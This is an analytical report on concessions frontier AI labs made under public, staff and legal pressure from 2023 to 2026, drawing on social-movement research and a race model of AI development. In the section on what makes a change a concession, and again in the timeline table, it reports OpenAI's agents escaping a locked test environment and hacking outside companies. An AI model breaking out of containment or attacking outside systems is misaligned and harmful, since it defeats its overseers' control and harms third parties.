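# Concessions frontier AI labs have made under public and activist pressure

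## What counts as a concession, and the main cases in order

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Since 2023 these companies have signed safety promises with governments, removed contract terms, revised a corporate restructuring and, in 2026, held back some training. In most of these cases somebody had been pressing for the change, but it is harder to establish how much the pressure contributed. It is also hard to establish whether a lab will ever make a concession that a rival can exploit, and observers disagree most sharply about this.

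### The labs and the people who press them

Labs compete first on capability, since customers and investors tend to follow the best model. Training one takes a lot of capital. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that OpenAI was reportedly valued at $300 billion and that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a fully normal company.

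Researchers are also scarce, and their preferences influence labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that he asked recruits who had come because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Lead time, the number of months by which one lab's best model is ahead of the next, is also short. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

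The people who press the labs differ mainly in leverage, their power to impose a loss on a lab that refuses. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, have considerable leverage over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its restructuring. Users can cancel subscriptions. Legislators can turn a request into law, and voters can give them a reason to do so. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described members of Congress realising, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could benefit politically from cracking down on AI.

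Staff can leave or threaten to leave. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a paper on AI researchers' campaigns in American and European labs, quotes advice that they "vote with their feet". Staff can also speak in public. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing, in this debate, means deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping development.

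Campaign groups and journalists can do little direct damage to a lab, and mostly try to influence people who can do more. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that boycotts threaten a company's resources indirectly, through the media. Courts can push labs toward concessions or away from them. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

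### What makes a change a concession

A concession is a change in a lab's conduct, plans or binding promises that outsiders or staff demanded and that the lab would probably have made later or not at all without their pressure. Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without that pressure, so the judgement rests on the timing of the change, what the lab had planned before, and whether something else explains the change just as well.

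A change that a statute or court order requires is legal compliance rather than a concession, even if campaigners wanted it. The distinction is less clear when a lab gives way before anyone orders it to. OpenAI left its nonprofit in control in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, neither of whom had yet ruled on the plan. A change made under that sort of legal threat can count as a concession. Anthropic's settlement of a copyright suit is closer to compliance. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) credit US copyright law with securing compensation and a change in how the company handles training data.

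An accident can also explain a change. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The breach was reason enough to pause without public pressure, though it may also give petitioners a new argument.

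Conviction is the hardest motive to separate from pressure. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. That may be true, but Anthropic employees had also signed the July statement, and Congress was restless. The definition includes the words "or not then" to cover cases like this, where a lab may have meant to act anyway but done so sooner because people were pushing.

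*Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, describes a model that Joseph Luders based on the American civil rights movement. In it, the target of a protest weighs disruption costs, the losses the movement can cause (its leverage), against concession costs, the losses that come from giving in. The target gives in when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. When both are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression. When both are low, it follows local custom.

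Turner and De Fazio then applied the model to Northern Ireland in 1968, where it failed for one central figure, the home affairs minister William Craig. Under the model, he should have wavered, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post over it and went on resisting for years. Beliefs can override calculations of self-interest. At an AI lab, they could lead to a costly change that nobody forced or a refusal that makes no commercial sense.

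### Four questions, and two kinds of cost

The same four questions apply to each case. Did anyone make a demand beforehand? Did the lab change its conduct? What did it lose by changing, both directly and relative to its rivals? Did it keep to the change?

A change counts as a concession only if someone had already demanded something like it. In an interview released on 12 September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do, but Berkowitz mentions nobody who had asked for that. Some demands are also partly the lab's own. Axios reported that Altman also said OpenAI had helped to shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier", so the statement is rather weak evidence of outside pressure on OpenAI.

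In this report, a lab makes a concession when it does something it otherwise would not have done, or drops a plan it otherwise would have kept. McDonnell and King, who study how companies respond to activists, distinguish concessions from prosocial claims, which are statements of good values that protect a company's image without addressing the activists' complaint. Much of the record since 2023 consists of voluntary commitments, public promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. Seven companies gave a set of these to the White House in July 2023, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed another set in September 2026, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns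 day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of that accord's terms as "police yourselves". Signing such a document is not by itself a concession under this definition.

Luders treats concession cost as a single quantity, but the argument about AI labs depends on dividing it in two. The direct cost of a concession is the money, time, secrecy or freedom of action the lab gives up, whatever its rivals do. The competitive cost is the lead time, capital, talent, customers or model capability the lab loses relative to its rivals.

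Suppose a new safety test costs $20 million and takes four weeks, and every lab must run it before releasing a model. A lab that was eight weeks ahead of its nearest rival keeps that lead, because the rival is delayed too. The lab pays $20 million, but the test has almost no effect on its competitive position. If only the leading lab runs the test, it pays the same amount, but its lead falls from eight weeks to four.

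The figures are invented, and real cases are messier. A flat fee of $20 million is a bigger burden for a small company than for Google, and "every lab" has to include foreign ones. A concession can even help a lab compete, if Amodei is right that responsible practices attract recruits. The direct sacrifice isn't always financial, either. Anthropic gave up some secrecy when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed it alone to embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab.

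It takes months or years to see whether a lab has kept to a change, and early reports often miss the outcome. Pi and colleagues found that victories over AI systems were frequently partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to treat enforcement as a separate stage. In one of their cases, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a benefits formula and had still not finished by 2026. Four frontier developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but three had yet to provide access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

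### Why refusals belong in the count

Collecting concessions and looking for what they share is an unreliable way to study them, because choosing cases by outcome can change the conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes took three well-known studies in comparative politics that had chosen cases this way, tested the same arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions each time.

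A list of only successful demands could mislead readers about why AI labs concede. Suppose campaigners make 100 demands, 90 of them harmless to a lab's competitive position and 10 damaging, and the labs grant nine of the harmless demands and one of the damaging ones. Nine-tenths of the successes are then harmless, and anyone reading the list would conclude that labs concede only where they lose no competitive ground. But the labs granted one in ten demands of each kind, so harm to their competitive position made no difference. Most of the successes were harmless because most of the demands were, which readers can see only if the refusals are counted too.

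Companies often refuse activists' demands. About one in four boycotts that get into the national media wins some form of concession, according to research by King described in CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). The rate for all boycotts may well be lower, because this figure covers only those that made the news. It also may not apply to companies selling AI, which are not typical boycott targets.

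Pi and colleagues did include failures, so they could compare them with successes. Four of their disputes ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In those four, the harm was immediate, its source was clear, and the institution had an easy alternative. Three others stalled despite visible coalitions: a face-recognition scheme in São Paulo's metro, Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, and the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause. In those three, the harm was still mostly potential and the demand challenged the institution's core interests.

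The sample draws on public sources, so like any such sample it misses some cases. It omits plans that a lab quietly dropped after an argument with its own researchers, which makes pressure look weaker than it is. It also omits demands that nobody made because they looked hopeless, which makes pressure look stronger than it is.

Between March 2023 and December 2026 the main demands on frontier labs, refused ones included, ran in this order.

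| Date | Lab | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | All frontier labs | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest models | None |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta | White House | Voluntary commitments on safety before release |
| November 2023 | Four developers | UK government, at the Bletchley summit | Promise of access for testing before release |
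| April 2024 | Google | Staff sit-ins against Project Nimbus | None |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | UK and South Korean governments, at the Seoul summit | Voluntary commitments on dangerous capabilities |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Former staff and journalists | Drops exit terms that penalised leavers for criticising it |
| February 2025 | Google | Staff protest of 2018, which had won a pledge against weapons work | Withdraws the pledge |
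| May 2025 | OpenAI | Two attorneys general, charities, former staff, a lawsuit by Musk | Leaves its nonprofit in control |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Restores GPT-4o, a model it had just withdrawn |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Bereaved parents' lawsuit, state officials | Adds protections for teenagers |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Hunger strikers outside their offices | None |
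| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Residents and voters worried about electricity bills | Promise to cover power costs that their data centres add |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Users and staff opposed to a Pentagon contract | Adds limits on domestic surveillance |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI | Break-outs by its own agents; staff calls for pacing | Pauses some training |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | Staff statement, legislators | Commits to embedded evaluators |
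| 29 September 2026 | Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta | White House | Voluntary accord on controls, audits and board oversight |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Staff statement, legislators | Announces a training delay of at least six weeks |

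## The view that labs concede only what rivals cannot exploit

People inside the labs often say that competition keeps any one company from slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that lab employees signed that July, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In September Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under his proposals, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, but limits on the rate of progress would need other companies to join and, for some kinds of coordination, government support.

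These remarks are about slowing down. The broader view is that a lab concedes to any demand, from outsiders or staff, when doing so leaves it no worse off against its rivals, and otherwise refuses.

Like the employees, some of the labs' critics do not expect a lab to give up much ground alone, but they take a less flattering view of the labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) wrote that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money", and that regulation can change what is profitable. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter published the same day, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was very concerned about the race but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. The employees imply that labs would slow down if everyone did, whereas Karpf thinks nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself at all.

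The labs would have reason to say this even if it were false, since "we can't do it alone" is a convenient excuse for doing nothing. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, it would show that their talk of pacing was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But a lab that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might also refuse to go first, so a refusal would be consistent with either explanation.

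### Why shopkeepers waited for each other

Luders's theory assumes that targets weigh disruption costs against concession costs. Turner and De Fazio report that Luders attributes targets' behaviour to a rational assessment of costs rather than to ideology or emotion. The theory also assumes that each demand has its own costs, so a company can grant one demand and fight another without being inconsistent.

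The costs a target faces also depend partly on what it expects third parties to do or not do, according to *Local Struggles*, a chapter on civil rights campaigns in the American South (Luders 2010). A shopkeeper who let black customers sit at the lunch counter might lose white customers to a shop that stayed segregated, so part of the cost of conceding depended on what competitors did.

Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, describe how businesses handled the risk of conceding alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains, Woolworths and Kress, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". In Nashville, six stores opened their lunch counters to black customers at the same time, on a trial basis and without advance publicity. Nine establishments in Durham also conceded after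 local economic and political leaders pressed them. A formal committee usually negotiated such plans.

Biggs and Andrews also compared 334 Southern cities. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them between February and mid-April 1960, and 90 of the 334 had at least one desegregated lunch counter by the end of 1961. After adjusting for local organisations, politics and economic conditions, Biggs and Andrews found that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation roughly fivefold. This is good evidence that pressure works on businesses, but weaker evidence that businesses have to move together, because a city counted as desegregated once one counter had desegregated. That second claim rests on local histories such as Austin's.

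The comparison with AI labs is imperfect, too, because a lab can't easily see whether a rival has stopped a training run, whereas anyone could walk into a Nashville store and see who was sitting at the counter. Authorities can also prevent a joint concession, as the city commission in Albany, Georgia, did when it blocked local businesses that were trying to give in. For AI labs, the nearest equivalent may be competition law, since Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging".

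### Why a racing team cuts corners

Models of technology races focus on competition between rivals and leave out protesters. The best-known one for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

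There are *n* teams. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals the loss, at

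*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise the chance to 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could profitably cut its own precautions and overtake it. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, making capabilities public raises the overall chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Berkowitz quotes Amodei arguing similarly that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or the Chinese projects will pull ahead.

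These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model there is one race, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and any added safety slows a team down. Real labs sell one model after another, a lab that comes second still has customers, and some safety work also makes a product better. Caution is therefore less of a disadvantage for real labs than for teams in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams which trust each other more could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

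### A simple rule

The two theories fit together. Luders's work shows how outsiders can make a refusal expensive, and the race model shows why a concession can cost more when a lab makes it alone. Let *d* be the cost of holding out, *c* the direct cost of conceding and *r* the competitive cost. A lab that concedes alone pays both *c* and *r*, so it concedes only if

*d* > *c* + *r*.

If all its rivals make the same change, nobody gains on anybody and *r* drops out. The lab then concedes if

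*d* > *c*.

Here are three invented cases, with costs in arbitrary units.

| Demand | *d* | *c* | *r* | Acting alone | With all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a contract clause | 4 | 1 | 0 | Concedes, since 4 > 1 | Concedes, since 4 > 1 |
| Pause training | 4 | 1 | 6 | Refuses, since 4 < 7 | Concedes, since 4 > 1 |
| Pause training, under a legal threat | 10 | 1 | 6 | Concedes, since 10 > 7 | Concedes, since 10 > 1 |

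The lab faces the same pressure and the same direct cost with the contract clause as with the ordinary pause. It treats them differently only because a rival can use the pause to catch up. Under the legal threat, a rival could still catch up during the pause, but refusing would cost the lab even more.

A pause that covers all rivals is hard to achieve. If it covers American labs but not Chinese ones, *r* shrinks but doesn't vanish. If *r* falls from 6 to 2, the lab accepts, because 4 is more than 3. If it falls only to 4, the lab refuses, because 4 is less than 5. Whether the lab accepts therefore depends on how long the pause is compared with the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the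 American lead is much shorter than that. If so, a domestic agreement could make a short pause acceptable to American labs, but not one as long as Lifland thinks necessary.

A lab that agrees to a joint pause may also cheat, because it can gain months on its rivals by secretly continuing after they stop. The condition *d* > *c* therefore explains why a lab would sign an agreement, but the lab will keep to it only if it would also lose more by cheating than it would gain. Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to verify that companies are keeping their promises, and compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf has a point under the rule, since the risk of being exposed by an evaluator will deter a lab only if it would lose something as a result.

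Some changes help a lab compete with its rivals, for instance in recruiting. If that advantage outweighs the change's direct drawbacks, the lab would benefit from making it even if nobody demanded it. Such a change is a concession only if, without pressure, the lab would have overlooked the benefit or acted on it later.

### What would count against the view

The legal threat in the table shows that the rule alone does not establish the view. Under the rule, a lab will give up ground to its rivals if refusing would harm it enough. The view that labs concede *only* what rivals cannot exploit therefore also requires that outsiders can seldom make refusal that harmful. Someone who believes that leverage can win concessions that help rivals could accept every line of the table and reject only this added claim.

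If the view is right, we should expect labs under moderate pressure to drop contract terms, publish policies and spend some money. We should expect them to endorse slowing down together but decline to do it alone. They should also become willing to accept a demand they have all refused once their competitors have to meet it too.

If this view is right, no lab should give up months of its lead on its own when the worst it faces is bad publicity. One clear case of a lab doing so would disprove the view, but it would take several to disprove the milder claim that labs usually concede only what rivals cannot exploit.

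A refusal would also count against the rule if the demand were easy to meet, gave rivals no opening, and came from someone who could seriously harm the lab. But many demands that give rivals no opening will fail because the people making them lack leverage. If a campaign can harm the lab by only 0.5 and making the change would harm it by 1, the lab refuses even when *r* is zero.

Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that at many points Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. That would be hard to reconcile with the view if Anthropic was under little pressure, because the rule says it should have avoided such competitive losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a more mixed verdict. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes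 doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressure that outsiders can't readily see. Such hidden pressure would make *d* larger than it looks, so a forced concession could pass for a voluntary sacrifice.

### The charge of circularity

The main objection to this view is that it can be made to fit any decision, so that it only restates what each lab did. Suppose a lab agrees to a demand that everyone thought would help its rivals. A defender of the view can reply that rivals must have been unable to exploit the concession, or the lab wouldn't have made it. If the lab refuses a demand that looked trivial, the defender can say that agreeing must have offered rivals some hidden advantage.

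The case of William Craig, the Northern Irish minister who did not fit Luders's model, shows how easily a model can be made to fit a case after the fact. Turner and De Fazio acknowledge that Craig might fit after all. His stance later put him at the forefront of loyalist politics, so he may have been calculating all along and wanted power outside the cabinet. They answer that the model still wrongly predicted his conduct as a minister, which they can say because they had worked out what it predicted for a minister in his position. If they had been free to choose the period and the kind of power after seeing the result, they could have made Craig fit.

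Someone could explain away a lab's concession in the same way. If the lab delays a model and then recruits well, they can always say the delay was good for business.

The best reply is to estimate the costs without looking at the outcome. Luders chose local struggles in which targets and third parties faced costs of different sizes, to check whether they responded as predicted. Biggs and Andrews measured how vulnerable each city's businesses were using figures such as the share of workers in retail, and used the total income of black residents to gauge their buying power. None of those figures depends on whether lunch counters were desegregated. They also stopped counting sit-ins in mid-April 1960, before any of the cities had desegregated its counters, so that they wouldn't confuse the pressure with its result. *Dynamics of political protests*, a study of how governments in different countries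 respond to protest, also separates the costs of disruption from the costs of concession.

Three kinds of evidence help show how much a concession would weaken an AI lab against its competitors: its lead time, its funding terms and its rivals' conduct. A lab that leads by three months loses little from a two-week delay but may lose first place if the delay lasts six months. Funding terms show whether investors can withhold money if the lab accepts the demand. Rivals' conduct matters because a lab loses little by making a change that its competitors have already made, but may lose a lot if they are free to ignore it. Estimating what the lab would lose by refusing also requires evidence of whether the people pressing it can veto its plans, how many customers or researchers might leave, and whether a legislature is about to act. All of this evidence should date from before the lab's decision.

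This will rarely produce numbers as neat as those in the table. It can usually show only that one loss was much larger than another, and close cases will stay undecided. The labs' own estimates need particular care because labs have a reason to exaggerate their losses, both when they want to refuse a concession and when they have just made one. A rival's release schedule or an investor's contract is better evidence, provided it was fixed before the argument began.

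## Two rival views: leverage wins costly concessions, or labs act for their own reasons

People who hold the leverage view agree that a lab can fall behind if it makes concessions its rivals don't. They expect it to concede anyway when refusing would hurt it more, and they think outsiders can create that situation fairly often. Others doubt that outsiders win much at all. They think labs make changes that suit them, either because the changes are an easy way to avoid stricter laws or because the labs' leaders believe in them.

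### What boycotts achieve

Much of the evidence for the leverage view comes from boycotts. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studied boycotts that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In one of his samples, 53 of 144 large listed companies (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Kellogg gives his success rate as one in four, based on 133 boycotts against 177 firms. This rate may be lower because it counts boycotts rather than companies.

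Media attention mattered most. King found in his 2008 paper that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got heavy coverage, and that coverage had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently fallen. Lost sales seem to matter less. King said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Shoppers keep to their habits, and the boycotters may never have been customers, as with the animal-rights activists who boycott KFC.

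King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, looked separately at how far a boycott lowered the target's share price and how much national coverage it got. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage but had no effect on the share price. Large companies were vulnerable to both effects, while spare resources protected a company from investors' reactions. A good reputation also calmed investors at first, but it attracted reporters. If a boycott lasted, the share price fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School, which is $700 million a day for a company worth $100 billion.

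These findings suggest that AI labs differ in how much pressure they can bear. Google can fall back on enormous advertising profits, which OpenAI lacks. But OpenAI's shares aren't publicly traded, so bad press can hurt it financially only through customers, recruits or its next funding round.

King's figures count any sort of concession, including small ones. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. The extra spending was a direct cost to Toyota, but it is hard to see how a competitor such as Honda could have exploited it. The boycott studies therefore show that companies make concessions in response to bad publicity, but not that they make concessions their competitors can exploit.

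Some companies targeted by activists only defend their image. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it found offensive, the company bought newspaper advertisements supporting "traditional American values on television". In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) found that boycotted companies commonly respond by making more prosocial claims like this.

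### Divided managers and legal vetoes

King points out that a few senior managers make a company's decisions, and that outsiders have fewer official ways to influence them than to influence a government. Disagreement among these managers can therefore matter a great deal, because one who already wanted a change can use bad press to win the argument, while managers who agree can wait for the story to pass. In 2017 King suggested that waiting might be the better choice for many companies because so many boycotts were competing for attention.

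Insiders also have credibility that outsiders lack. According to Kellogg Insight, King found that shareholder activism affects a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts do, because analysts assume that shareholders know things the public doesn't. The finding concerns shareholders, not employees, but lab researchers know even more than shareholders. If the same reasoning applies to them, a public split between a lab's staff and its leaders should worry investors and legislators more than a street protest does.

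Baron's *Private Politics* uses its title term for conflicts between activists and companies that the two sides resolve without relying on the law. In such a conflict, activists can only make refusal more damaging to the company. An official with a legal veto, by contrast, can stop a plan altogether, so the company stands to lose everything the plan was worth, however little the public cares. That is why opponents of OpenAI's restructuring went to the two attorneys general. Johnston, who applies lessons from animal-welfare campaigns to AI in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* and other posts, set up a tool that helped people write to them, noting that attorneys general are elected.

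### Concessions before a campaign begins

A company may also give way before anyone protests. Baron's *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* models an activist who makes a demand and threatens a harmful campaign, and a company that changes its conduct in advance to prevent or soften the campaign. The company does less when campaigns are expensive or when conceding to one would still leave it with lasting harm. If Baron is right, some of the effect of pressure will be invisible, because companies will have changed before any protest took place.

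Extreme activists can help moderate ones win larger concessions. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) describes an online experiment about two firms that track internet users for advertisers. A cooperative group can endorse one of the firms in return for stronger privacy protections. A confrontational group then attacks the other firm with a damaging hacking campaign. The firms compete for the single endorsement, and they offered more when the confrontational group could do more harm. Participants who played the cooperative group gave some of their own resources to the confrontational one, since a worse threat brought them better offers. But the rules forced the targeted firm to give in, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real companies do.

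Senator Bernie Sanders may be taking the confrontational role in the AI debate. Berkowitz described Sanders's push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI as the "more extreme alternative" to what the labs' chief executives endorsed in September 2026. Compared with a ban, embedded evaluators look like a small concession. Cathy Rogers, who studies the climate movement for the research group Social Change Lab, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety campaigners could learn from that movement's mix of tactics.

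*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* also describes a case that fits both the leverage view and its main rival. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting standards for such financing, the Equator Principles, and a decade later 80 banks in 34 countries followed them. The campaign changed an industry, as the leverage view would predict. But Citigroup accepted the standards together with competitors, which fits the view that labs concede only what their competitors cannot exploit.

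### Eggs and frontier models

Tyler Johnston ran corporate campaigns at the Humane League, an animal-welfare charity, and now leads the Midas Project, a watchdog that uses the animal movement's tactics on AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. Johnston concluded from that earlier work that a company gives in when it expects holding out to do it at least as much harm as giving in, which is close to the condition *d* > *c*. Johnston thought this rule explained most outcomes but called it a simplification and a speculation from experience.

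Johnston doubted that the method would carry over to AI. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays a low double-digit percentage more for one ingredient. It can calculate that cost in advance, and a moderately sized campaign can cost it more than switching would. A lab that falls behind in AI might lose far more, and nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. Johnston inferred that a campaign would have to create a "ridiculous amount of financial risk" to win meaningful safeguards.

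So a campaigner who believes in leverage arrived at nearly the same worry as people who think competition decides everything. But competition also makes it riskier for a lab to refuse demands. If losing a month to its rivals would hurt a lab badly, losing fifty engineers to them probably would too, and customers who object to its conduct can switch to a competitor.

The historian Rutger Bregman made that case about customers in *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, a March 2026 opinion piece in the Irish Examiner supporting a boycott of OpenAI. He argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. The black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted one bus system in 1955 rather than all of segregation. He wrote that leaving Facebook meant losing photographs and friends, and the campaign to delete it failed, whereas cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and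 the alternatives are just as good. He added that OpenAI's market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year and that the company was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026.

Bregman's argument conflicts with King's finding that boycotts rarely reduce sales much. King's evidence is more systematic, since Bregman picked a handful of famous cases. But the boycotts King studied all date from before 2006, and few of the targets probably had customers who could switch to an equal product in ten seconds. Bregman's argument may therefore hold for ChatGPT even if it doesn't hold for boycotts in general.

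### Promising a little to forestall a law

The sceptics' first explanation is that labs make promises to avoid legislation. The standard model of this behaviour is in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper on pollution that appeared in a journal in 2000. In the model's first stage, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, the public sees these cuts and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes effort because people have to inform themselves and coordinate. If the public organises, it and the companies lobby against each other, and the outcome determines how much more the companies must cut. In the third, the companies produce and sell their goods.

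The companies can therefore do just enough to make lobbying not worth the public's trouble. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Without any voluntary cuts, a law would require cuts worth 10 to the public. Voluntary cuts worth *v* would raise that eventual total to 10 + *v*/4, since part of the voluntary effort would come on top of what the law demands. Organising costs the public *F*. The public gets *v* if it does nothing and 10 + *v*/4 − *F* if it organises, so it stays at home when

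*v* ≥ (4/3)(10 − *F*).

| Public's cost of organising, *F* | Voluntary cuts needed to prevent a law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Companies wait for the law, which requires only 10 |
| 4 | 8 | Companies cut 8 and no law follows |
| 10 | 0 | Companies do nothing and no law follows |

Companies restrain themselves only when it is moderately hard for the public to organise. If organising is very hard, companies have nothing to fear, and if it is very easy, buying off the public costs them more than obeying the law. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies can forestall a law in more circumstances when they act together.

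The result can still be good for the public. In the middle row, the public gets cuts worth 8 for nothing, whereas fighting for the law would have brought 10 at a cost of 4. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, both companies and consumers do better when companies forestall a law than when the two sides fight over one. A lab could likewise make a promise purely to avoid legislation and still leave the public better off.

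Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with proportionally more members of conservation groups had lower releases. Their analysis accounts for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups, but it doesn't establish what the companies feared. They take membership as a sign that regulation might be coming, but conservation groups can also organise boycotts and embarrass a company in the press. The government had required companies to disclose their releases from 1987, which would have helped the groups do both.

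Labs' promises are also easier to reverse than the cuts in the model, which are binding because, for instance, a company has built them into its factories. A lab can drop a voluntary commitment by changing a web page, so the public has less reason to be satisfied with one. But even weak promises may satisfy people. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was largest when every company in an industry joined, which is close to what happens when all the leading labs sign a set of mild promises together.

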